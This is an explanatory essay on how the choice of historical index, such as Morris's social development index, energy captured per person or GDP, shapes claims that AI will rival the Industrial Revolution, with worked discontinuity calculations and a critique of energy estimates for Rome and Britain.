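# How the choice of historical index changes arguments that AI rivals industrialization

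## The claim that AI rivals industrialization, and what counts as a break

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from an economy of farms, workshops and muscle power to one of factories, machines and coal. It began in Britain, and historians usually date its first phase from about 1760 to 1830. In those decades cotton manufacturers mechanized spinning, iron makers switched from charcoal to coke, and James Watt and other engineers turned the steam engine from an inefficient mine pump into a machine that could drive a mill. Other countries industrialized during the nineteenth century, and many only in the twentieth, so most of the effects on world output, population and living standards came well after 1830.

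People who expect a great deal of artificial intelligence (AI) often say it will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, or more. Comparing changes two centuries apart requires a common scale. This is usually an index, a single series of numbers that stands for something broader, such as output or social development. An index can be a physical quantity, such as the energy each person uses, or a composite score that combines several measures by a fixed rule. It can also be gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Whoever builds the index decides what goes in and how much each part counts. Those decisions affect how large and how sudden industrialization looks, and therefore how much AI would have to do to match it.

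In Britain, a count of steam engines, a productivity series and a wage series would put the start of the Industrial Revolution decades apart. Steam power came into use there in the late eighteenth century. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) summarizes work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found gains from steam only after 1830, because the industries that first used it made up a small part of the economy. In Robert Allen's account, output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and wages kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

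### The history of humanity in one chart

The best-known argument that uses a historical index to show the importance of computers opens *The Second Machine Age* (2014), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT. The chapter appears in WBUR's *Will Smarter Computers Lead To A Better World?*. It begins with the question of which developments in human history mattered most and lists candidates: the domestication of animals, farming, writing, the great empires and religions, and Columbus's voyage. Each has its advocates. Brynjolfsson and McAfee propose to settle the matter by looking for whatever "bends the curve" of history, so they need a measure of history to plot.

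Brynjolfsson and McAfee use the historian Ian Morris's social development index, which scores societies from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE on energy use, city size, war-making capacity and information technology. Morris scored a Western and an Eastern region separately, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee average the two. For the year 2000, the West's 906.37 points and the East's 564.83 average to 735.6. They plot this average beside world population and find the two lines nearly identical. Both rise slowly for thousands of years, then turn upward by "almost ninety degrees" just over two hundred years ago.

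The rest of the argument has three steps. First, the turn coincides with the Industrial Revolution, in which the steam engine stands out. Early engines turned only about one percent of the energy in coal into work, and Watt's improvements between 1765 and 1776 more than tripled that share. Second, steam mattered so much because it freed production from the limits of human and animal muscle. Third, computers now do for mental power what steam did for muscle power. The conclusion is that a vast boost to mental power should greatly benefit humanity, because mental power is at least as important as physical power for mastering the world.

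Only the first step of the argument uses the chart, which supports a claim about how large industrialization was. The move from steam to computers is an analogy that depends on the premise about mental power, for which the opening chapter offers no measurement. Brynjolfsson and McAfee are careful to leave open whether the new machines will bend the curve as sharply as steam did. The match between the chart's two lines also adds less evidence than it seems to. People and index points are different units, so each line needs its own vertical scale, and a suitable choice of scales can bring many pairs of late-rising lines close together.

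The economist Carlota Perez objects to dividing history into two machine ages. *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2017) counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each with its own infrastructure, industries and cheap inputs: canals and water-powered machinery, then railways, then steel and heavy engineering, then oil and mass production, then information technology. Each took decades to show in the economy. The canals and machines of the first began to spread in the 1770s but, by Perez's reckoning, made a real difference only after 1800. People who see two machine ages expect a second major change in the trend, while those who count five revolutions expect another in a regular sequence. A long-run index with few data points would merge all five into one rise.

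### Transformative AI

Two years after the book, Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy turned the comparison into a definition. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called AI transformative if it brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

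- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of total world wages.
- It could itself be the technology that drives the transition, for example in surveillance or autonomous weapons.

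Only the wage condition includes a number, and it has a base year, 2016, whose prices or shares fix the weights of everything else. The condition is met once AI is able to do half of that year's paid work. This could happen before employers had handed much of that work over to AI, and without any change in the series for output or energy. Karnofsky makes the general point that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the broad one.

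In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone observed that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause change comparable to the industrial revolution, even when the advances are specific. Luke Muehlhauser offered one answer in a note for Open Philanthropy. He had found that most readers took the comparison to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, a far smaller change than intended. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The transition that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger on these measures than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the later industrial revolutions.

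In a footnote to that note, Muehlhauser says that developments in AI may have locked in its effects by the end of the forecast period, but he does not expect the effects themselves to have arrived by then. He suggests that the effects of industrialization may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most came later. An observer in 1810 with a perfect world index would have seen little change. A flat index is therefore weak evidence against a transition already under way, but anyone who claims that one is under way needs evidence other than the index.

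### Claims of 2025 and 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the most quoted numerical comparison between AI and industrialization. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) reports his forecast to *The Guardian* of change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". According to McDowell (2026), he used almost the same words at Stanford in June 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. In a podcast covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he explained that "10 times faster" means a decade instead of a century. He doesn't name a quantity that grew during industrialization and would grow by ten times that amount now.

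*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the development of superhuman AI, opens by predicting that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. It does not tie "impact" to an index either. The scenario has many numbers, but those in its early chapters describe the AI industry and have no counterpart in 1800: computation used in training, company revenues, spending on data centers, and the speed-up of AI research.

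The newest major claim has the widest support among economists. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announces a short statement signed on July 13, 2026, by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Brynjolfsson is one of its four organizers. The signatories write that AI could transform the economy in a way "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Wright's *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution* (2026) quotes the line and calls the comparison a Silicon Valley trope. GDP is the natural reading because the signatories refer to the economy. They also mention possible major gains in living standards, as Fortune (2026) reports, and GDP per person would be a closer measure of those. They specify neither a series nor a threshold, and they hedge the forecast with "may"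 and "could". The organizers are more definite about speed. Anton Korinek, an organizer on leave from the University of Virginia at the AI company Anthropic, says that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has made a claim that uses a specific index, world GDP growth. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, lists growth of 10 percent a year among definitions of AGI by economic effect, and traces it to a remark he made in February 2025. At that rate the world economy doubles in a little over seven years. Anyone with access to national accounts could check whether growth has reached 10 percent, but they couldn't check a claim about "impact" this way.

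### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold the main opposing view, which they set out in an April 2025 essay and restated that September in a guide, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but not quickly. They call AI "normal" as an alternative to treating it as something like a separate species, and add that the word is "not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

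Their reason is that an invention takes effect in stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, early users learn to work with the products, and then organizations, professions and laws adapt. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, illustrates the stages with software. Large language models are the capability, an AI code editor is the product, individuals who make simple apps are the early adopters, and extremely personalized software would be the adaptation. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. Factory electrification is the standard precedent. Perez, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, describes how factory owners first kept the steam-age layout, with one central power source, and took another generation to give each machine its own. The effect on American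 productivity took about thirty years to appear.

Progress in AI capabilities therefore does not count against this view. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough should not make readers more skeptical of it, nor should a disappointing model win them over. Evidence against it would have to come from a series that measures use and effects. If output or incomes began to grow several times faster within a few years of a new capability, the stages between a capability and its economic effects would have taken much less time than they think.

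*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the thesis and suggests that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, a change can take decades and still differ in kind from what came before, as industrialization did. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) takes a middle position. It argues that industrialization exceeded the limits on earlier growth but unfolded in waves, and that AI is "neither a singular break nor merely incremental progress". Such disputes are hard to settle while "break" has no agreed meaning.

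Electricity spread during the long rise that steam began, and it has no bend of its own on a long-run chart. This could mean that electricity was less important than steam, or that growth would have slowed without it. AI would likewise produce no bend if it only kept an existing growth rate going.

### Four tests of a break

A break, or discontinuity, is a larger change in a series than its earlier trend would suggest. At least four measures of change are in common use, and they can give conflicting results for the same data. Let A be the value at the start of a period, B the value at the end, and t the number of years between.

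- Absolute rise: B − A.
- Multiple: B ÷ A.
- Change in annual growth rate. The rate over the period is g = ln(B ÷ A) ÷ t, where ln is the natural logarithm. For slow growth this is almost the same as the ordinary percentage rate. One then compares g with the rate g₀ of an earlier period, either as a difference, g − g₀, or as a ratio, g ÷ g₀.
- Years of earlier progress delivered at once: the number of years the old trend would have needed to get from A to B, minus t. If the old trend added a fixed amount r each year, this is (B − A) ÷ r − t. If it grew by a fixed percentage, it is ln(B ÷ A) ÷ g₀ − t.

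The absolute rise and the multiple measure the size of a change, so they can test for a break only when compared with the same figures for earlier periods.

The years measure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that was gaining two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, but now stands at 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. It subtracts the elapsed time so that catching up to the trend doesn't count as a jump, as when a century passes without progress and then all the progress expected in that century arrives at once.

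Much depends on the old trend, and the method leaves room for judgment in choosing it. The researchers consider straight lines and steady percentage growth, and try other shapes only when the data very clearly require them. When unsure, they favor steady percentage growth. They also decide where the trend begins, and may start a new one once a faster pace has lasted for more than one reading.

An invented series shows how the measures can give different results. Suppose an index has values of 80, 100, 150, 300 and 900 at one-century intervals.

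| Century | From | To | Absolute rise | Multiple | Growth per year | Ratio to previous rate | Years needed at previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 100 | 20 | 1.25 | 0.22% | – | – |
| Second | 100 | 150 | 50 | 1.5 | 0.41% | 1.82 | 182 |
| Third | 150 | 300 | 150 | 2 | 0.69% | 1.71 | 171 |
| Fourth | 300 | 900 | 600 | 3 | 1.10% | 1.58 | 158 |

The fourth century has by far the largest absolute rise, adding 600 points compared with 220 for the previous three combined. It also has the highest growth multiple, though by a smaller margin. At the third century's growth rate, the index would have taken about 158 years to triple. It tripled in 100, about 58 years sooner, which is a substantial discontinuity on the AI Impacts scale.

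The growth rates, however, rise by a smaller factor each time, from 1.82 to 1.71 to 1.58. Had the rate risen by a factor of 1.71 again in the fourth century, the series would have reached about 981 instead of 900. So the fourth century has by far the largest rise, but no upward break relative to the earlier acceleration. Measured in differences rather than ratios, the change in the growth rate still gets larger, from 0.18 to 0.29 to 0.41 percentage points.

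The choice of trend changes the years measure just as much. The figure of 58 extra years uses the third century alone as the baseline. If the baseline is the average growth rate of all three earlier centuries, about 0.44 percent a year, the fourth century delivered about 149 extra years, which crosses the line from substantial to large. If it is a straight line through the third century, rising 1.5 points a year, the fourth century delivered 300. All three figures are correctly calculated from the same five numbers. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses another baseline for AI, a hyperbolic curve fitted to ten thousand years of world GDP. The percentage growth rate of such a curve rises as the series gets larger, so faster growth is expected and only growth faster than the curve would be a break.

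The spacing of the readings also affects whether a break appears. Suppose a historian finds one more figure for the invented series, 424 in the middle of the fourth century. Growth then stays at the old 0.69 percent a year for the first half of the century and rises to 1.50 percent, more than double, in the second half. The series now has a break from the earlier acceleration that the century figures did not show. Series that reach back thousands of years often have one reading a century or fewer, so they will make some sudden changes look gradual.

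The tests give very different results for Hassabis's forecast, depending on how "ten times bigger" is read. Suppose the index's rise from 300 to 900 represents industrialization, and AI's effect takes a decade. Ten times the absolute rise would take the index from 900 to 6,900, which requires growth of about 23 percent a year. Ten times the multiple, a thirtyfold increase, would take it to 27,000, which requires about 41 percent a year. Ten successive triplings, one each year, would take it to about 53 million, several thousand times the final value under the first reading.

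Researchers have the same freedom in choosing what to measure. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists eight possible metrics, including cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it, the number of injuries and the value of cotton. A machine can cause a jump in one metric and barely change another. AI Impacts also excluded measures that someone could construct to contain a jump, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to a particular street. An honest index of civilization is much less contrived, but choosing one after seeing how each index bends raises the same problem, because the result can guide the choice.

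### Linear and log scales

Equal vertical distances represent equal amounts on a linear scale and equal multiples on a logarithmic (log) scale. On a log scale, the step from 10 to 100 is therefore as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000, and steady percentage growth makes a straight line. In the invented series, the fourth century takes up 73 percent of the total height on a linear chart and 45 percent on a log chart. The log line still curves upward because the growth rate keeps rising, but it has no sharp corner.

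A chart with a linear scale can show a sharp turn even when the growth rate hasn't changed. If a quantity doubles every century for a thousand years, its growth rate is constant, but just over half of the total rise falls in the last century, so the line seems to lie flat and then shoot up. Removing the last three centuries and rescaling the chart produces the same shape, with the apparent turn three hundred years earlier. Fitting a long period into a narrow chart adds to the effect. On a chart ten centimeters wide that covers ten thousand years, two centuries take up two millimeters, and almost any large rise within them looks vertical.

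The "almost ninety degrees" turn that Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe therefore depends partly on how the chart is drawn. The turn may still be real, because a series that grew by a tiny fraction of a percent a year for millennia and then by one percent or more bends on a log chart too. The linear chart is the right one for questions about amounts, such as how many more people are alive or how much more coal they burn, while the log chart is the right one for whether growth itself changed.

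### Size, speed, people and places

Claims about AI and industrialization often conflate size and speed. Size is how far a series has moved once the change is complete, and speed is how long the move took. Hassabis and the signatories of the July 2026 statement predict a larger and faster change. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with them mainly about speed. An index with one reading per century could not settle that disagreement, because a tripling over ten years and a tripling over a hundred give the same final figure. Annual data could, and so could evidence of how people fare during the transition. A long-run chart shows only a rise over the period when, as Kishtainy describes, the hand-loom weavers of Manchester worked eighteen hours a day for collapsing wages.

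Totals and figures per person can differ even more. Suppose the invented series is a country's total output, and its population at the same five dates is 80, 100, 150, 300 and 600. Output per person is then 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1.5. Economists call an economy like that of the first three centuries Malthusian, meaning that extra people absorb nearly all the extra output and income per person hardly moves. Total output shows no break from its earlier acceleration in the last century, but output per person grows only in that century. Since output per person had not grown before, its old trend would never have reached 1.5, and the years measure has no finite value.

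Growth in the leading region can similarly differ from growth in the world. If a region with 5 percent of world output triples its production while everyone else stands still, world output rises by 10 percent. Early industrial Britain was in roughly this position, so a British series turns upward well before a world series does, and an average over several regions falls somewhere between. The chart in *The Second Machine Age* plots total world population alongside an average of two leading regions' scores. One of the four parts of those scores, energy, is measured per person.

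## Energy captured per person

Energy use is one of the four parts of Ian Morris's index, and the one closest to a physical quantity. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, defines energy capture as all the energy that people take from their surroundings as food, fuel and raw materials. Food includes feed for working animals and for animals that people later eat. Fuel covers wood, coal, oil, gas, nuclear power, wind and falling water. Raw materials are those used for houses, clothes, metalwork and pots. The unit is kilocalories per person per day, and one kilocalorie is the same as one calorie on a food label.

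The energy a person captures as food can grow only so much. People who eat much less than 2,000 kilocalories a day for long become unable to work and die early, and people who eat much more than 3,000 become obese and ill. Counting animal feed can raise the food total to about 10,000 kilocalories a day in a meat-rich modern diet, because one calorie of meat takes about ten calories of feed. Most of the historical growth in energy captured per person has therefore come from fuel and materials.

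### Where the numbers come from

Morris starts from a diagram that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in *Scientific American* in 1971. Cook gave six figures: 2,000 kilocalories for proto-humans, 5,000 for hunters, 12,000 for early farmers, 26,000 for the farmers of northwest Europe around 1400, 77,000 for industrial western Europe around 1860, and 230,000 for the "technological" societies of about 1970. Morris notes that Cook named no sources for these figures. He uses them to set a norm for each way of life, then looks for evidence of how far a particular time and place departed from it.

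The evidence is weaker for earlier dates. The United States figure for 2000, about 230,000, comes from United Nations statistics. For 1900 and 1800, Morris combines population figures with estimates of fossil and plant fuel use, many of them from the energy historian Vaclav Smil, and arrives at 92,000 and 38,000. He notes that Cook's 77,000 for 1860 falls between these two figures, but this is a weak check because any number in that wide range would have passed.

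Morris calls his figure of 32,000 for 1700 a guess, though he thinks it is probably within 10 percent of the truth. He reaches it by ruling out higher and lower figures. If the figure had been above 35,000, the eighteenth century would have added too little energy to supply its new industry and transport. If it had been below 30,000, trade, farming and industry would have expanded for three centuries on hardly any more energy than the 26,000 of 1400. The argument for this lower limit relies on an unsourced number from Cook.

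For earlier periods, Morris uses archaeological evidence such as house sizes, animal bones, shipwrecks and traces of lead pollution. These show whether consumption was rising or falling, but not how many kilocalories people used. He estimates that by analogy with better-documented farming societies, then links one period to the next. For example, estimates of Byzantine incomes around the year 1000 are about a fifth below those for Rome, so he sets the Western figure for that date at 26,000 kilocalories, compared with 31,000 for Rome. He is more confident in his figure of 4,000 for the hunters of 14,000 BCE, because the needs of the human body and studies of living foragers limit how far off it could be.

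The series describes only the most developed region at each date. Morris's slides at the Hoover Institution accordingly label it "peak energy capture".

### The break after 1800

In Morris's Western series, energy capture falls from 31,000 in 1 CE to 25,000 in 700 and recovers to 27,000 by 1300. It then dips and returns to 27,000 by 1500.

| Century | From | To | Absolute rise | Multiple | Growth per year | Ratio to previous rate |
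|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 27,000 | 29,000 | 2,000 | 1.07 | 0.07% | – |
| 1600–1700 | 29,000 | 32,000 | 3,000 | 1.10 | 0.10% | 1.4 |
| 1700–1800 | 32,000 | 38,000 | 6,000 | 1.19 | 0.17% | 1.7 |
| 1800–1900 | 38,000 | 92,000 | 54,000 | 2.42 | 0.88% | 5.1 |
| 1900–2000 | 92,000 | 230,000 | 138,000 | 2.50 | 0.92% | 1.04 |

Growth was already speeding up before 1800, but far more slowly than it did afterward. At the eighteenth-century rate, the rise from 38,000 to 92,000 would have taken about 515 years. It took 100, so the discontinuity is about 415 years, well above the 100 that AI Impacts calls large. The discontinuity is still large under other baselines. It is 800 years if a straight line is drawn through the eighteenth century, and about 7,700 using the average growth rate from 1 CE to 1800.

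Energy captured per person rose by a much larger amount in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but at the nineteenth-century growth rate the same rise would have taken only about four years longer. On a log chart, the line bends once, around 1800, and then stays almost straight through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers.

Morris describes the nineteenth-century change as a 242 percent increase, but energy captured per person rose to 2.42 times its starting level, which is an increase of 142 percent. The error would matter to anyone who used the figure to set a target for AI. Starting from 230,000, a 242 percent increase gives about 787,000, while multiplying by 2.42 gives 557,000.

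The even growth of the last two centuries is less certain than the bend, because the series has only one reading per century. Cook's figures suggest that growth was less even. If his figure of 77,000 is placed at 1860, energy capture grew by about 1.2 percent a year from 1800 to 1860 and by 0.4 percent a year from 1860 to 1900. His figure of 230,000 for about 1970 equals Morris's for 2000, which would mean growth of 1.3 percent a year from 1900 to 1970 and none from 1970 to 2000.

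The leading region that Morris measures also changes, from Britain in 1800 to northwest Europe and the northeastern United States in 1900 and the United States in 2000, so part of each century's rise comes from the change of region. The economic historian Paolo Malanima puts daily energy consumption in 2016 at about 200,000 kilocalories per person in the United States and Canada, and at more than 100,000 in western Europe. A series that stayed in western Europe might therefore show only modest growth after 1900.

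Malanima finds that world energy consumption was no more than 10,000 kilocalories per person in 1800–20. It was two to two and a half times as high by 1913, and by 2016 it had reached 57,000, about 2.3 to 2.9 times the 1913 level. Malanima's world figure for the early nineteenth century is about a quarter of Morris's figure for the leading region, but the two series have much the same shape. In both, growth speeds up once, early in that century, and is roughly steady afterward.

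### Organic and fossil-fuel economies

The historian E. A. Wrigley attributes the bend to the source of the energy. In what he calls an organic economy, almost all energy comes from recent plant growth. Plants feed the people and animals that supply muscle power, and wood supplies heat. Plants capture less than half a percent of the sunlight that reaches them, and the supply of land is fixed, so one use of land can expand only if another shrinks. More sheep meant less grain, for example, and using charcoal to smelt the iron produced in the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with woodland (VoxEU). Adam Smith and David Ricardo concluded from such limits that growth had to end.

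A fossil-fuel economy uses plant growth stored over geological time, so its energy supply no longer depends on the area of its fields and forests. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley generously estimates that plants in early modern England and Wales could have provided as much energy as 56 million tons of coal a year, though the practical limit was very much lower. By the 1850s the two countries were using the equivalent of more than 60 million tons a year.

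Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, which VoxEU reproduces, are more detailed than Morris's series. They give annual energy use in terajoules, averaged over decades. The growth rates are calculated from the middle of one listed decade to the middle of the next.

| Decade | Total energy | Coal | Coal's share | Growth of total per year | Growth of coal per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 65,130 | 6,930 | 11% | – | – |
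| 1600–09 | 78,060 | 14,540 | 19% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 1650–59 | 116,820 | 39,060 | 33% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 1700–09 | 168,940 | 84,000 | 50% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 1750–59 | 230,850 | 140,810 | 61% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1800–09 | 517,080 | 408,680 | 79% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1850–59 | 1,835,300 | 1,689,100 | 92% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

Coal use grew about as fast in the early seventeenth century as in the late eighteenth. Soft Machines' *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels* puts average growth at about 1.7 percent a year from 1560 to 1800, with coal overtaking firewood early in the seventeenth century. Per person, coal use roughly doubled every fifty years for three centuries, so on a log chart it is close to a straight line with no break.

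Total energy does have a break after 1750. Population growth accounts for part of it. The rest occurs mainly because a fuel whose use had grown steadily for two centuries now made up most of the total. A fast-growing part hardly affects the sum while it is small, but once it is large, the sum grows faster even if the part never speeds up.

Plant material has the opposite effect in Morris's series, where it makes the nineteenth-century rise gentler. In 1800, fossil fuel supplied only 7,000 of the 38,000 kilocalories, food and feed 6,000, and wood and other plant material the remaining 25,000. By 1900, fossil fuel had grown almost sixfold to 41,000, while the total had grown 2.4 times to 92,000. Morris defends the gentler rise by arguing that statistics of industrial output leave out wood and muscle, which much of the new output replaced rather than added to. His own breakdown doesn't fit this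 argument well, because plant material also rose, from 25,000 to 43,000, and accounts for a third of the century's increase.

Wrigley's figures also differ from Morris's on how Britain got its energy. Divided by populations of roughly 5.4, 9.5 and 19 million, they come to about 20,000 kilocalories per person per day in the first decade of the eighteenth century, 36,000 a century later and 63,000 in the 1850s. The middle figure is close to Morris's 38,000 for 1800, but about 28,000 of it is coal, four times what Morris allows for fossil fuel. Wrigley does not count raw materials, and Morris's fuel data may describe a wider area, so the two totals may agree partly by luck. After 1800, the growth rate of energy per person roughly doubles in Wrigley's series, from about 0.6 to 1.1 percent a year, while in Morris's it rises fivefold. Wrigley's English data still show a break, but a much smaller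 one, because more of the change happened before 1800.

### Rome and the pre-industrial ceiling

Morris puts the Roman core at 31,000 kilocalories in the first century CE, almost level with northwest Europe in 1700. He concludes that agrarian societies had a ceiling at about 25,000 kilocalories of non-food energy. In his account, empires came up against this limit for nearly 2,000 years, until British entrepreneurs learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion. The evidence for a ceiling in the Western series is that two peaks seventeen centuries apart are about equally high. If the Roman estimate is wrong, the series no longer supports a ceiling at that height.

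Historians who estimate Roman GDP usually start with the food people needed and add a percentage for everything else. Morris disagrees with them mostly about this percentage. The ones he reviews range from 33 to 75, but he thinks the right one is about 400, because later farming societies burned large amounts of wood and because Roman sites are rich in goods. One dump in the city of Rome holds the remains of 25 million olive oil jars. If food came to about 6,000 kilocalories, adding 75 percent gives 10,500, and adding 400 percent gives 30,000.

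Smil's estimate is lower still. In a 2010 book on how Rome and the United States differ, he suggested that Americans use thirty to fifty times as much energy as Romans did. By Morris's conversion, that puts Rome between 4,600 and 7,700 kilocalories. Smil allowed each Roman 180 to 200 kilograms of wood a year. Morris replies that Smil himself had earlier estimated that farming societies in colder climates burned as much as 2.5 tons per person, and eighteenth-century northwest Europeans and North Americans three to six tons. This is a good objection to Smil's figure but a weaker one to an estimate of around 10,000 kilocalories, because Italy is warmer than northwest Europe and, according to Malanima, the modest differences in energy use among agrarian societies depended mainly on temperature.

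Malanima (2013), in *Energy Consumption in the Roman World*, argues that energy use per head in the ancient Mediterranean was the same as in every agrarian society from the fifth millennium BCE to the nineteenth century. All of them relied on food, firewood and fodder. Together with his figure of no more than 10,000 for the world in 1800–20, this implies a Roman level about a third of Morris's. His argument goes against the trend among historians of Greece and Rome, who have come to stress rising output per person, as Lo Cascio and Malanima note in *Ancient and Pre-Modern Economies*.

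Wrigley's data give Malanima some support. England and Wales used about 13,000 kilocalories per person per day in the 1560s, and according to VoxEU, Italy's use was very similar at its unification three centuries later. Morris's figure for the Western core in 1500 is 27,000. Part of the gap arises because Morris counts building materials, fibers and other raw materials that Wrigley and Malanima leave out. England was also not the leading region in the 1560s.

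A lower Roman figure could remove the ceiling or lower it. If Rome was at 10,000 and northwest Europe reached 32,000 in 1700, then European energy use more than tripled before steam power mattered. In that case, there was no ceiling near 31,000, and industrialization followed a long rise in energy use. But if Malanima is right about agrarian societies in general, most of Morris's figures before 1700 are also too high. The ceiling would then be around 10,000 to 13,000, and the later rise to modern levels would be larger than Morris shows.

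### Primary energy, useful work and energy services

Energy capture measures primary energy, the energy in the fuel and food people consume. Useful work is the part of that energy that ends up as motion, heat or light where someone wants it. An energy service is the result, such as a warm room, a lit street or a ton of grain moved a mile.

Primary energy use and the services that energy provides can grow at very different rates. A mine owner who replaced an early steam engine with one of Watt's could pump three times as much water with the same coal, or the same amount of water with a third of the coal. In the second case, energy capture would fall even though the mine stayed just as dry. A series of primary energy therefore understates the growth of services whenever machines become more efficient.

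Energy capture also does not reflect what was new about steam. Until the early eighteenth century, coal could supply only heat. Motion came mostly from muscle, with a little from wind and water. The steam engine turned heat into motion, and Morris and Wrigley both treat this as the decisive step. Yet coal use per person doubled every half-century both before and after the engine appeared. A salt works that burns coal for heat adds as much to the index as a spinning mill that burns the same amount for motion.

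In early industrial England, energy use rose faster than output. In *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2026) find that England and Wales produced about $0.21 of GDP per kilowatt-hour before industrialization, $0.11 in its early phases and about $0.13 in the following decades. Judging the growth of the English economy by its energy use would therefore have overstated it almost twofold. Contucci and colleagues attribute the fall to inefficient machines, which owners adopted for profit before anyone understood the science behind them. Soft Machines argues that demand for industrial heat drove England's early switch to coal more than steam engines did. If so, inefficient engines can explain only part of the fall. Malanima finds no such gap for the world between 1820 and 1913, when a 1% rise in energy use accompanied a 1% rise in GDP.

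### AI on the energy index

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of all electricity. A kilowatt-hour is about 860 kilocalories, so on Morris's scale this is about 120 kilocalories per person per day for a population of 8.1 billion.

Morris's method calls for the leading region, here the United States. The agency attributed 45 percent of the total to the United States, or about 1,300 kilocalories per American per day. A measure of primary energy should count the fuel burned in power stations, which might raise this to around 3,000, a little over one percent of 230,000. The figure covers all data centers, including those that stream films and store photographs.

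To grow by a factor of 2.42, as it did in the nineteenth century, energy capture would have to rise by 327,000 kilocalories per person per day, from 230,000 to 557,000. If data centers alone accounted for the increase, they would need about 23 processors for every American, each drawing 700 watts day and night, the maximum power of Nvidia's H100 chip. American data centers would then use about 1.7 times as much electricity as the whole world did in 2024.

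A small share today could become a large one later, as English coal's did. The International Energy Agency found that data centers' electricity use had grown by about 12 percent a year since 2017. At that pace, 1,300 kilocalories would become 327,000 in about 49 years, half the time that the nineteenth-century rise took, though this is an extrapolation and not a forecast.

At the twentieth century's average growth rate, energy capture per person in the United States would reach 557,000 in about 97 years without AI, so reaching that level alone would not be a break. Repeating the fivefold jump in the growth rate is a much stricter test, since energy capture would have to grow by about 4.7 percent a year and would pass 557,000 in under 19 years.

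The recent trend sets a much easier test. Cook estimated 230,000 for about 1970, Morris 230,000 for 2000, and Malanima 200,000 for the United States and Canada in 2016. Their methods differ, but together the estimates suggest that energy use per person in North America has not grown for decades, so even growth of one percent a year would count as a break from the trend.

### Robots and the industrial explosion

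AI could also raise energy use by expanding the rest of industry. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that this expansion could happen in three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, giving every building site and factory expert guidance. Davidson and Hadshar think this could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. Next, robots take over the manual work, and robot factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with existing physical technology this stock of machines could double about once a year. In the last stage, microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

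The argument depends on removing a limit on ordinary growth. A company can build more machines but not more workers, so each additional machine eventually adds less output. If robots do the work, workers and machines increase together, and growth can lead to further growth.

The first stage alone would exceed the nineteenth-century rise if energy use grew in step with output, as Malanima found it did in the first century of industrial growth. A tenfold increase would raise energy use from 230,000 to 2.3 million kilocalories per person. The second stage would be fast even if robot-run industry began with only one percent of current American energy use, or 2,300 kilocalories per person. If it doubled every year, it would add 327,000 kilocalories per person in a little over seven years.

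The weak point is that everything robots need, including mines, power stations, transmission lines and chipmaking equipment, would have to grow at a similar pace, or the slowest of them would set the limit. Robots could build many of these, but they would also need sites, permits and buyers for their output. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such steps to take decades. Energy statistics would be a good test of this disagreement, because robot factories that doubled every year would soon show up in them.

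### Large changes with little energy

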